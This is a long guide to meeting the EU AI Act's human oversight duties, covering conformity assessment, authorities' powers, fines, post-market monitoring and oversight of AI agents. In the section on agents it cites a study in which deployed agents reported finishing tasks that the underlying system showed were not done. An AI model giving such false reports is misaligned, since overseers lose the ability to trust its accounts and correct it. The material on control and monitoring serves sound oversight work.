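According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a provider applying to a notified body must submit the complete technical documentation and the documentation of its quality management system. Where relevant and necessary, the body also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.

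Annex VII doesn't mention tests with human overseers. But the notified body has to assess conformity with all of Section 2, including Article 14, so it could reasonably ask for such a test when the provider relies on people to catch errors.

For facial recognition, the notified body might ask whether the two reviewers judge independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider shows 1,000 false matches to two reviewers, and each confirms 100 of them. If their errors were independent, both would confirm about 10 of the same matches. If both confirmed 60 of the same matches instead, the second reviewer confirmed 60% of those the first had confirmed, compared with about 4% of the rest (40 of 900). The second reviewer may have seen the first one's answers, or both may have misjudged the same blurred images. The notified body could ask the provider to repeat the test with the first reviewer's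 answers hidden from the second. If the number stays near 60, the images are the more likely cause, and the provider can't claim that using two reviewers cuts false confirmations to 1%.

A notified body can get access to the model itself only if it submits a reasoned request and shows that it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity. Access would seldom help much in checking human oversight, because the body can't tell from the model's parameters whether a reviewer was paying attention.

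If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. After the sale, the body carries out periodic audits, may run additional tests during them, and can visit the premises where the provider designs and tests the system. The provider must report any intended change that could affect compliance, so a product manager at a facial recognition company who wanted to remove the second reviewer's separate screen would need the notified body's assessment first. The product manager who shortens the CV system's hold does not have to inform anyone outside the company unless the change triggers another duty.

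The tumour software gets similar scrutiny. The original Article 43(3) gave notified bodies under product law the power to examine data, require tests and, as a last resort, access the model. The 2026 amendment adds examination and continuing surveillance of the quality management system. These notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for Annex I products apply.

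### Which authority will ask?

After the sale, the provider's main reader is a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Article 74* page assigns different systems to different authorities:

- For the bank's credit model, it is normally the national authority that supervises the bank.
- For the tumour software, it is normally the authority that already monitors medical devices.
- For facial recognition used by the police, it is the data protection authority or another authority that meets the same legal conditions.
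- For the CV system, it is whichever authority the member state designates.

These readers may look for different things. A financial supervisor will know statistical models but may have little experience of testing whether bank staff notice a wrongful refusal, whereas a device authority already deals with errors people make with equipment. A provider can't assume that they all understand a term like "residual risk" in the same way.

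The amendment also made the AI Office the only supervisor of certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office will therefore check a hiring tool that a large AI developer sells and bases on its own model, but a national authority will check a similar tool that the CV company builds on the same model. Exceptions to the AI Office's role include critical infrastructure, Annex I products and systems that banks provide.

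Some providers don't yet know which authority will oversee them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Italy and Ireland had set up their market surveillance authorities by the time of the amendment, but several other countries had not yet appointed theirs.

Older systems may be exempt from these checks. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to a high-risk system sold before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that first sells its hiring tool in November 2027 might not have to produce an oversight file while the design stays broadly the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

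### What authorities can demand

When an authority sends a reasoned request, the provider must supply all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate that its system meets the Section 2 requirements (Future of Life Institute, *Article 21*). Article 74 also gives authorities access to data and, in limited cases, source code. The table applies these powers to the five-day hold. Its last column is an inference from the wording, not official guidance.

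| What the authority can obtain | Conditions | What it could find out about the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Information and documentation (Articles 21 and 74) | A reasoned request under Article 21; relevance and necessity under Article 74 | Why the provider chose five days, and whether recruiters failed earlier tests |
| Automatic logs (Article 21) | A reasoned request, and the logs must be under the provider's control | When each rejection left, and whether a recruiter had opened the application |
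| Training, validation and testing data (Article 74) | Relevant and necessary for the authority's task | Whether the test applications resembled real ones |
| Source code (Article 74) | A reasoned request; the code is necessary to assess conformity, and tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents are exhausted or insufficient | Whether some part of the software can bypass the hold |

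The condition on logs could affect who has to supply them. The provider can hand over the logs if the CV system runs on its own servers, but if the system runs on the employer's servers, the authority may have to go to the employer. A provider that wants to use evidence from real use to defend its oversight measure should therefore secure access to the logs in its contract.

An authority will rarely need the source code to assess human oversight. It can check the hold by creating test rejections and seeing when they are sent. It would need the code only if those tests left real doubt, for example because some rejections went out early and nobody could reproduce the fault.

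For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also enter business premises, copy records and ask staff to explain facts or documents. Its officials could ask the employee who signed the oversight report why the company set the minimum at 100 corrected errors and not 120. If the employee could only repeat the report's wording, that would be weak evidence of the company's quality management. The AI Office can also accept binding commitments from a company and order it to keep documents and data. It can publish its decisions with the company's name, and if it publishes any on oversight, other providers will learn what kind of evidence was insufficient.

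### When a rights body wants to know

An equality body may be more interested in who was rejected than in whether the file is complete. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* page shows that, before the amendment, such a body could request documentation on Annex III systems itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it has to go through that authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. The new right also covers "any information or documentation", and the paragraph no longer limits it to Annex III systems.

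If the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody has infringed rights law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test "through technical means". For the CV system, testers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap, to see whether the model penalises the gap. It is less clear whether "technical means" also covers testing the recruiters. An equality body might therefore prove that the model discriminates but be unable to measure how much of the discrimination the recruiters correct, so the provider needs its own evidence of those corrections.

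### Orders and fines

When an authority finds that a risky system doesn't comply, Article 79 requires the authority to order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, normally within a maximum of 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers systems that customers already have and can include disabling them, under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

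Fifteen working days is too short to design a new oversight measure and test it with recruiters for six weeks. The CV company would probably need a cruder measure, such as blocking every rejection until a recruiter approves it. The company would benefit from planning that fallback in advance, including how many hours it would take employers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* page gives the maximum fines. Breaches of a provider's or deployer's main obligations can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and now small mid-caps, the limit is the lower figure. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum of 7.5 million euros or 1%.

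| Company | Breach of the main obligations | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with a turnover of 3 million euros | Up to 90,000 euros | Up to 30,000 euros |
| Large company with a turnover of 2 billion euros | Up to 60 million euros | Up to 20 million euros |

The rule on misleading information is another reason for providers to describe oversight precisely. If an authority asks how the CV system works and the company replies that a human reviews all decisions when recruiters see only half of them, the reply may itself be an offence. Sending the one oversight test that recruiters passed and leaving out the two they failed may also be an offence.

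Authorities must also consider circumstances such as whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what technical and organisational measures it had taken, how it cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself. A dated test plan and an honest estimate of missed errors could therefore help a provider even when its oversight measure proves inadequate. Member states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

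### What Spain's agency recommends

The most detailed official guidance on oversight comes from Spain. Its agency AESIA published sixteen non-binding guides, dated December 2025, after a trial in which companies worked through the Act's requirements under supervision. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the guides cover subjects such as conformity assessment, quality management, risk management, oversight and technical documentation. The technical documentation guide follows Annex IV closely and has a section on oversight measures.

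The oversight guide lists 32 documents that a provider or deployer could prepare.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The interface for monitoring the system | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The mode that produces deliberate errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A person in or on the loop, and stopping the system | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 1 |

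Nineteen of the provider's twenty documents are manuals, such as one on how the deployer can interrupt the system and another on how it can monitor the system's accuracy. The twentieth describes how the provider governs development. None of the 32 items on AESIA's list is a test report. The list includes a manual for the deliberate-error mode, for example, but not the results of using it. The CV company could therefore prepare every document on its side of the list without recording how many wrongful rejections recruiters catch.

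Much of the list is also not specific to oversight. The first 24 items mostly repeat the same kinds of document for other requirements, such as data governance, logging and cybersecurity. Only the last eight deal with governance, deliberate errors, the level of autonomy and interruption, so a provider with little time should start with those.

AESIA's division of labour suits commissioned software better than finished products. AESIA expects the deployer to write down the requirements the system must support and run acceptance tests to confirm that it supports them, and it leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer. A public agency ordering a system for granting aid could do all this, but an employer buying a finished hiring tool can't write the requirements after the tool has been built. Article 14(3) also requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before sale. The CV company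 should therefore not leave a gap in its own file, even though AESIA assigns the document to the customer.

The checklists have the same limits. In its checklist manual, AESIA (2025) describes twelve spreadsheets, including one for human oversight. A company rates each recommended measure by whether the measure is documented and implemented. A measure that is both counts as fully adapted, even if recruiters ignore it. There is no rating for a measure that the company has tested and found ineffective. The spreadsheets help a company find missing measures, and it can add measures of its own, such as the five-day hold. During the trial, a government department accepted or rejected each addition.

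### What the Commission and the standards bodies still owe

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include risk management and oversight, but the amended text sets no deadline. Interoperable Europe, a Commission platform, announced that during 2026 the Commission would develop guidance on complying with the high-risk requirements. The Commission's May draft on classification was open for consultation until 23 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May, that draft has no formal timetable for adoption either, although the Commission plans to agree it before the rules apply.

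A future standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, may be more useful to assessors. According to VDE, it will set out the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act and help notified bodies to assess consistently. Providers will find it much harder to rely on manuals alone if the standard specifies results from tests with overseers. If it specifies only descriptions of measures, notified bodies may accept files with little evidence of whether those measures work.

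For now, a provider should keep legal duties apart from advice and from its own conclusions. For the five-day hold, the distinction looks like this:

| Evidence | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of the oversight measures needed | Legal requirement | Annex IV |
| Test reports, dated and signed | Legal requirement | Annex IV |
| A description of the hold for employers | Legal requirement | Article 13 |
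| A test mode with deliberate errors | Recommendation | AESIA |
| A log of both the proposed and the final decision | Recommendation | AESIA, building on the general logging duty in Article 12 |
| The share of errors that recruiters catch | Inference | Article 9(8) requires tests against thresholds, and the provider relies on this share |
| Proof that recruiters in the test had as much time as the instructions assume | Inference | Without it, the test says little about real use |
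| Separate risk estimates with and without recruiters | Inference | An assessor can see how much depends on them |

A provider could challenge the inferences by arguing that Article 14 requires it only to enable oversight, but that argument is weak if the provider has subtracted the errors it expects recruiters to catch.

### What courts have made of human involvement

Article 14 doesn't apply until December 2027, so no authority can yet have found a provider in breach of it. The closest exercise so far may be the Spanish trial, which included a simulated conformity assessment. Data protection law offers some real cases, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has long made it matter whether a person genuinely took part in a decision.

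Europe's data protection authorities explained in guidelines on that article that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. A company may therefore lose if it can prove only that an employee was involved.

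In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered an earlier step in the process, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. This can be true even when a bank employee signs off on the loan decision, if the score has in effect already determined the outcome.

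These rulings concern whether a decision was automated, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a system's design lets people reduce risk, so they don't transfer directly. A recruiter could take a real part in every decision and still miss most of the wrongful rejections. But the rulings suggest that a sceptical authority examining the CV system would ask what recruiters knew about each applicant, whether they could change the result, and how often they did.

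## What must the provider do once the system is in use?

Only data from live use can show how often recruiters change the system's results in practice. The test before sale measured how well recruiters caught errors over a few days, with one version of the software. Because risk management under Article 9 continues throughout the system's life, the provider has to find out whether the test findings still hold.

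### Why oversight weakens

Overseers get used to correct outputs, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that recruiters who have seen months of sensible rejections will look less carefully for a wrong one.

Workloads also change. Suppose applications to the employer rise from 10,000 to 14,000 a month, while its recruiters still have 250 hours, enough to check 5,000. The share they check falls from half to 36%. If the system wrongly rejects 1% of applicants and recruiters correct 57% of the errors they see, the wrongful rejections left after review rise from about 72 a month to about 112. That exceeds the limit of 100, even though the software hasn't changed.

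A change in another AI system can also weaken oversight. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set how readily it alerts ward staff. If the first system's provider recalibrates it, the second may perform worse even though its own provider changed nothing. Nurses could then get too few alerts about patients whom the first system now rates as low-risk. Article 72(2) therefore requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

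### How information reaches the provider

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs that Article 12 requires must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor operation. Article 12 prescribes specific data only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends choosing what to log based on the risk assessment and the intended purpose. The CV company relies on recruiters, so its logs should show when a recruiter opened each application, what they decided, and when the decision took effect.

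CEN-CENELEC's logging draft, prEN 18229-1, has separate headings for events that indicate a potential substantial modification, support post-market monitoring, or help deployers monitor the system. It incorporates requirements from a second draft, FprEN ISO/IEC 24970, so a provider needs both documents to follow prEN 18229-1.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short if applicants complain later than that. The company could keep monthly totals for longer, since these need not identify anybody.

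Providers can't learn from logs about an error that nobody noticed. Applicants are often best placed to know that the system misread their CV, but they will complain to the employer, because they have probably never heard of the provider. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 recommends a channel for deployers to pass on such feedback. Where applicable, the instructions for use must also describe how affected people can contribute to monitoring.

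The provider's post-market monitoring plan sets out how it will collect and analyse all this. The European Commission's *Article 72* page shows that collection must be active and systematic, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The Commission's voluntary template, due by September 2027, replaces the harmonised plan that the 2024 Act prescribed. The Commission presented this change as giving businesses more flexibility. Banks, and manufacturers with a monitoring plan under product law, may add the AI elements to their existing plans if the protection is equivalent.

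### What to measure

Clause 9.4.3 of the EN 18286 draft requires the provider to use qualitative or quantitative indicators to track whether its risk controls work, but does not specify which ones. These four indicators would suit the CV system.

| Indicator | Possible warning | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Recruiters overturn fewer rejections because they have stopped looking for errors | The model has improved |
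| Time per review | The typical review falls from three minutes to 40 seconds | More applications are clearly unsuitable |
| Alerts left unanswered | Recruiters don't open flagged applications before the five-day hold ends | Applicants withdrew before anybody needed to look |
| Errors found later in cases a person approved | Complaints reveal misread dates that recruiters had passed | The employer has made it easier to complain |

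The provider should decide in advance what will trigger action. Clause 9.4.7 distinguishes single events, several events within a period, gradual drift, and deviations within a tolerated range. A single rejection sent after a recruiter has blocked it is enough to justify an investigation. A fall in review time matters more if it lasts.

### What does a 1% override rate mean?

Suppose that at each of two employers, recruiters review 2,000 of the system's rejections in a month and overturn 20, or 1%. The rate may be low because the system is accurate or because the recruiters are inattentive. To find out, each employer asks an independent reviewer to recheck a random 400 of the 1,980 rejections that its recruiters let stand.

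| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections overturned | 20 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 |
| Errors found in the recheck | 1 of 400 | 16 of 400 |
| Estimated errors among all 1,980 | 5 | 79 |
| Estimated share of errors that recruiters caught | 80% | 20% |

At A, the system makes few mistakes and recruiters catch most of them. At B, recruiters miss about four out of five of the system's mistakes. The estimate for A is rough, because a single error in the sample is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 42% at the usual 95% confidence level. For B, the upper limit on the catch rate at the same confidence level is about 30%, which is clear enough to act on.

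The independent reviewer shouldn't see the system's score or the recruiter's decision, since either could influence their judgment. The reviewer should also recheck some of the overturned rejections, because the calculation assumes that recruiters were right to overturn all 20.

The CV company's monitoring plan needs such a recheck. The company expects recruiters to overturn about 28 rejections a month and will investigate if the number falls below 18. Chance alone would cause that in fewer than 2% of months, so false alarms should be rare. But if the system's wrongful rejections double from 100 to 200 a month while the share recruiters catch halves, recruiters will still overturn about 28. More than 170 wrongful rejections would then go out each month without triggering an investigation.

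### Limits on access and on monitoring workers

If the system runs on the employer's servers, the provider may not be able to see any of these figures, because Article 72(2) refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. Under clause 9.4.6 of the draft, a provider that can't detect problems without the deployer must include in the instructions for use any monitoring requirements needed to mitigate risk. The employer could then calculate the indicators itself and send the provider only monthly totals.

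Article 72(2) also excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. A company that sells facial recognition to the police may never learn how often the second reviewer rejects a match that the first one confirmed.

Override rates and review times also show how individual recruiters work. If the logs link these figures to a person, they are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so the employer needs a legal basis and may collect only what is necessary. National employment law can add conditions. In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer that uses AI to evaluate its recruiters from these logs may be deploying a second high-risk system, because Annex III covers AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

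Individual scores could also distort the results, because a recruiter who fears that a low override rate looks lazy can overturn a few rejections at random. Team totals reduce this problem and are usually enough to judge whether the oversight measure works, though in a team of one or two they still identify people.

### From a finding to a correction

Suppose rechecks over three months show that recruiters now correct only 25% of the errors they see, down from 57%. If the system makes 100 wrongful rejections and recruiters review half the applications, about 88 wrongful rejections remain. The company cautiously estimates that recruiters cause up to 20 more themselves, which brings the total to about 108. This exceeds the limit of 100, so the company has reason to think that the system no longer complies with Article 9.

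Article 20 then requires the provider to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk as defined in Article 79, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem if there is one, and inform the market surveillance authority and any notified body that issued a certificate.

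The right correction depends on the cause. If the catch rate fell only at one employer that had halved its team of recruiters, the company should first raise this with that employer. If it fell everywhere, the design is the more likely cause. As a stopgap, the company could block every rejection until a recruiter approves it. Even at a catch rate of 25%, this would leave about 95 wrongful rejections, just within the limit, but employers would have to provide 500 hours of review a month instead of 250.

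Meanwhile, the company could redesign the screen so that recruiters note their own view before they see the score, and test the new design with recruiters. The new catch rate goes into the risk management file, the new design and signed test report into the technical documentation, and any new staffing needs into the instructions. Employers need to know what changed and why. Clause 9.6 of the draft also requires the provider to review whether a correction worked. In this case, that means another round of rechecks.

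### Serious incidents

Some findings also require a report to the authorities. The deadlines below come from European Commission's *Article 73* page.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, such as serious harm to health or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

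These periods are maximums, because the provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. They run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that waits a week before telling the provider may use up about half of the 15 days. If necessary, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

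The AI Act requires providers to report a widespread infringement within two days, but the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 leaves these infringements out of its two-day category. A provider that followed the draft could therefore report one 13 days late. For example, a hiring tool that discriminates in the same way in three member states could cause a widespread infringement.

The provider's duty to report remains even when a person made a decision between the system's output and the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats harm as indirectly caused by an AI system when, for example, a wrong analysis of a scan leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis. The draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. But if the provider's file predicts that recruiters will miss 43% of the wrongful rejections they see, the provider could hardly call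 such a miss unexpected.

The draft guidance limits reporting of fundamental rights infringements to those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity. A penalty for career gaps that mainly excludes women might qualify, but one misread date would not. The Act's definition contains no such threshold, so a provider should check the final guidance before relying on the threshold. For medical devices, reports under Article 73 cover only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and device law governs reports of harm to patients.

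After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance counts software updates and changes to log files as such changes. The CV company should therefore tell the authority and save a copy of the affected version and its logs before it replaces the model.

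### When a change to oversight needs a new conformity assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). CERRE proposes that guidelines should include changes to human oversight arrangements among the changes that may affect compliance. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, as CERRE summarises it, a modification is substantial, roughly, if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures.

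| Change to the CV system | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider cuts the hold from five days to one without having assessed this before | Probably | Recruiters may stop fewer wrongful rejections |
| The new screen makes recruiters note their view first, and tests show that they catch more errors | Probably not | The purpose stays the same and the risk falls |
| The provider cuts the hold to four days, after assessing three to seven days before the first sale | No | The initial assessment covered the change |
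| A supplier's new model makes errors that recruiters find harder to spot | Probably, unless planned | Oversight works less well although its functions are the same |

The first case is less certain if a new test shows that recruiters catch enough errors within one day. The definition in Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, whereas the European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to changes that "may affect" it, so a cautious provider would repeat the assessment. CERRE notes that, under the product guide, a company needn't repeat tests of aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The CV company could therefore rerun the oversight test and keep its cybersecurity results.

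Changes planned in advance do not require a new assessment, because the definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) expressly confirms this for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the technical documentation describes the changes. Draft EN 18286 applies the same approach to "other situations". It suggests documenting the expected effect on performance, the test methods and acceptance limits, the update procedure, and any training that users will need.

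Before the first sale, the company could test both the five-day hold and human approval of every rejection, and document when it would switch from the hold to approval. It could then introduce this stopgap as soon as the catch rate falls, without first repeating the conformity assessment. A clause that lets the company "adjust oversight as necessary" would achieve little, because nobody can assess an unspecified change.

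## What if the system acts faster than a person can follow?

The five-day hold works because a late rejection harms nobody. Other high-risk systems can't wait. Suppose software controlling a power grid, which Annex III can cover as part of critical infrastructure, disconnects an overloaded line within 50 milliseconds. An engineer needs several seconds to read the alarm, and waiting for the engineer's approval could destroy the equipment the software protects.

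Volume and long chains of steps can also defeat oversight. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. Suppose a hiring agent takes 40 steps for each applicant, such as opening the CV, looking up a former employer and booking an interview. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time and the errors are independent, it will make at least one error for about 18% of applicants. With 10,000 applicants a month, the agent takes 400,000 steps. Recruiters who spent ten seconds approving each step would need about 1,100 hours a month.

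### Does Article 14 require real-time intervention?

Under Article 14(1), people must be able to oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (European Commission consolidated text). This wording refers to the period of use, not to every action, and Article 14(4) requires the abilities it lists for overseers only "as appropriate and proportionate". *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that, outside biometric identification, the Act requires a person to intervene before a decision only if the risk analysis shows a need for it. On this reading, reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if nobody can undo it and the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

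*Regulating AI Agents* is more pessimistic, arguing that Article 14(4) naively assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if the designer anticipated those events, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, so both may fail when an agent does something new and irreversible.

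A person can do part of the oversight before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that this is compatible with Article 14, and links its design requirements to the overseer's ability to understand the system and interpret its output. For example, a recruiter might read and amend the hiring agent's plan before the agent contacts anyone. But Article 14(4)(d) also covers the ability to override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", so approving a plan in advance is unlikely to be enough on its own.

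The grid software acts too fast for engineers to veto a disconnection, but they can still reconnect the line, change the settings and take the software out of service. This is oversight during use, and it can prevent later wrong disconnections. It can't prevent the first one, so the provider shouldn't count the engineers' oversight as reducing that risk.

### What the draft standard covers

In the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, clause 5.2.4 is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and clause 5.2.5 is headed "Overload and conflict". DIN's contents list shows that each clause takes up less than a page, so neither is likely to set out a detailed method. Both belong to the part on "Risk-management integration" and come before the clauses on the three kinds of oversight measure. A provider would therefore probably have to show in its risk analysis that real-time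 intervention is infeasible and then choose a different measure, rather than treat infeasibility as an exemption.

The word "technical" is probably important. An engineer could not approve a disconnection within 50 milliseconds, however many staff were hired. A recruiter who receives 500 rejections a day to review is overloaded, but the employer could hire more recruiters or the provider could send them fewer cases. A provider that called this technical infeasibility would be excusing a staffing or design problem.

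An overloaded recruiter who has signed off 500 cases in a day is also at real risk of being blamed when the system fails. TechDispatch recommends that organisations prevent human oversight from being misused as a fallback for responsibility in this way. "Conflict" could mean contradictory alerts or overseers who disagree. Whatever the clause covers, the hiring agent needs a rule for when one recruiter approves a rejection and another blocks it. Letting the block win is safer because somebody can still send the rejection later.

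### Substitutes and the evidence they need

When a person can't follow each action, the provider can limit what the system does or change when people review it. Only some of these measures are human oversight. The Act doesn't explicitly separate oversight from design controls, but a useful test is whether the measure would still reduce the risk if nobody were watching. If it would, the provider should record it as a design control in the risk management file.

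| Measure | Example | Evidence needed | Credit as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on unattended action | The agent can send at most 50 emails in any hour | Tests that try to exceed the limit, including after a restart, and the reason for choosing 50 | Design control |
| Approval before irreversible actions | A recruiter approves each rejection | A complete list of irreversible actions, tests that none can bypass approval, and the recruiters' catch rate at realistic volumes | Oversight, enforced by a software lock |
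| Automatic safe state | The grid software hands over to conventional protection when its sensors disagree | Tests with simulated faults, the rate of false triggers, and an analysis of why the state is safe | Design control |
| Delayed effect | The five-day hold | Tests of the delay, and proof that people review cases within it | Design control for the delay, oversight for the review |
| Review by sample | Engineers recheck random disconnections every month | Random selection, a sufficient sample, accurate reviewers, and a way to correct what they find | Oversight, mainly against repeated errors |

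A limit can make a slow human response useful. If the hiring agent can send 20 emails a second and a recruiter takes five minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, 6,000 wrong emails could go out. With the cap in the table, at most 50 could go out in that time.

Sampling protects future cases better than past ones. If reviewers recheck 299 random decisions and find no errors, the provider can reject an error rate of 1% or more at the 5% significance level, assuming that reviewers spot every error. But in a system that makes 100,000 decisions a week, an error rate just below 1% would still produce nearly 1,000 wrong decisions a week. The people affected benefit only if somebody can trace and reverse those decisions.

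The file should credit each measure only with the errors it stops. Suppose the hiring agent would wrongly reject 400 people a month, and an automatic check that compares two readings of each CV prevents 250 of those rejections. Recruiters then catch 90 of the other 150, or 60%, which leaves 60. The file should credit 250 to design and 90 to human oversight. If it credited all 340 to human oversight, recruiters would appear to catch 85% of errors instead of 60%.

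### AI agents built on general-purpose models

Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover them and a high-risk agent must meet the same requirements as any other high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited tenders for work on evaluating their safety and security.

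Other guidance doesn't fill the gap. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the draft international guidance on oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026, but that guidance is about data protection law. It confirms that an organisation remains responsible for what its agent does with personal data, however autonomous the agent is.

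According to Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose count as one system for classification, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent ranks applicants and another only sends emails, the provider should analyse the whole chain, because the harm occurs when the email goes out.

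Limits on an agent have to work outside the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. An agent that summarises emails should have permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. In the CV system, the email software could likewise refuse to send any rejection the recruiters haven't approved.

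The overseer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. The same paper cites a study in which deployed agents reported completing tasks when the state of the underlying system contradicted those reports. The recruiter's screen should therefore show what the email server sent and what the applicant database contains, rather than the agent's summary.

The provider then has to decide which actions need human review. Sending every action to a reviewer meets the literal requirements of Article 14 but defeats its purpose, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes approval for high-impact actions, an undo function where feasible, and closer scrutiny of borderline cases, such as a credit score near the cut-off. While an action waits for approval, the agent should pause only the steps that depend on it. The hiring agent could keep booking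 interviews for other applicants, but it shouldn't give away an applicant's interview slot until a recruiter has approved the rejection.

The paper also suggests letting deployers adjust how much the agent does alone. A provider that allows this should test the most autonomous setting it offers, since some employers will choose it.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave problems to fix. For example, it may already have invited three applicants to interview and told a fourth that the job is filled. A safe state for an agent therefore includes a record of which actions it has completed, which of them can still be reversed, and who will reverse them.

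### Getting information from the model's supplier

The company that sells the hiring agent probably didn't train the model, so it depends on the supplier to learn how the model fails. Article 53(1)(b) requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough information to have a "good understanding" of the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Article 53(2) exempts suppliers of most free and open-source models from this duty, unless the models pose systemic risk.

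*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the information duty is too vague. A supplier could report that its model performs well on many kinds of tasks and add a few general caveats, and the Act gives the provider few ways to demand more. The code of practice for general-purpose models also contains little about overseeing agents.

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires is a better place for specific commitments. The hiring company could ask for:

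- test results on how often the model chooses the wrong tool or misreports what it has done
- an identifier for each model version, and access to a fixed version for a stated period
- advance notice before the supplier changes or retires that version
- the data the company needs for its own logs

A small company may struggle to get all this from a large supplier, though the Commission's planned guidelines on the value chain may clarify what such a company can insist on. Until then, a company that can't find out how a model fails should run its own tests and let the agent do less unattended.

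### What if the model changes?

A fixed version helps only until the supplier retires it. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and an oversight test with recruiters takes six weeks, the company has 18 days left for everything else. It should negotiate a longer notice period, and it can plan for the switch by setting out in its initial conformity assessment the tests a new version must pass. A version that fails could still draft rejections for recruiters to send, if the company has tested that arrangement.

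Agents can also change without a new version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats an agent's choice of tools from a documented list as covered by the initial assessment. The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour drifts as it accumulates memories or combines its tools in new ways, because the Commission's guide to product rules relies on there being a distinct update, and gradual drift doesn't involve one.

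The paper recommends regularly saving the agent's tool list, memory and rules so that the provider can tell drift from ordinary random variation. It concludes that a company can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose drift it can't trace. This is severe but reasonable, because a provider that doesn't know whether the agent still behaves as it did in testing can't rely on its oversight tests. The hiring company could avoid much of the problem by fixing the tool list and clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy.

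### Do automated monitors support oversight or replace it?

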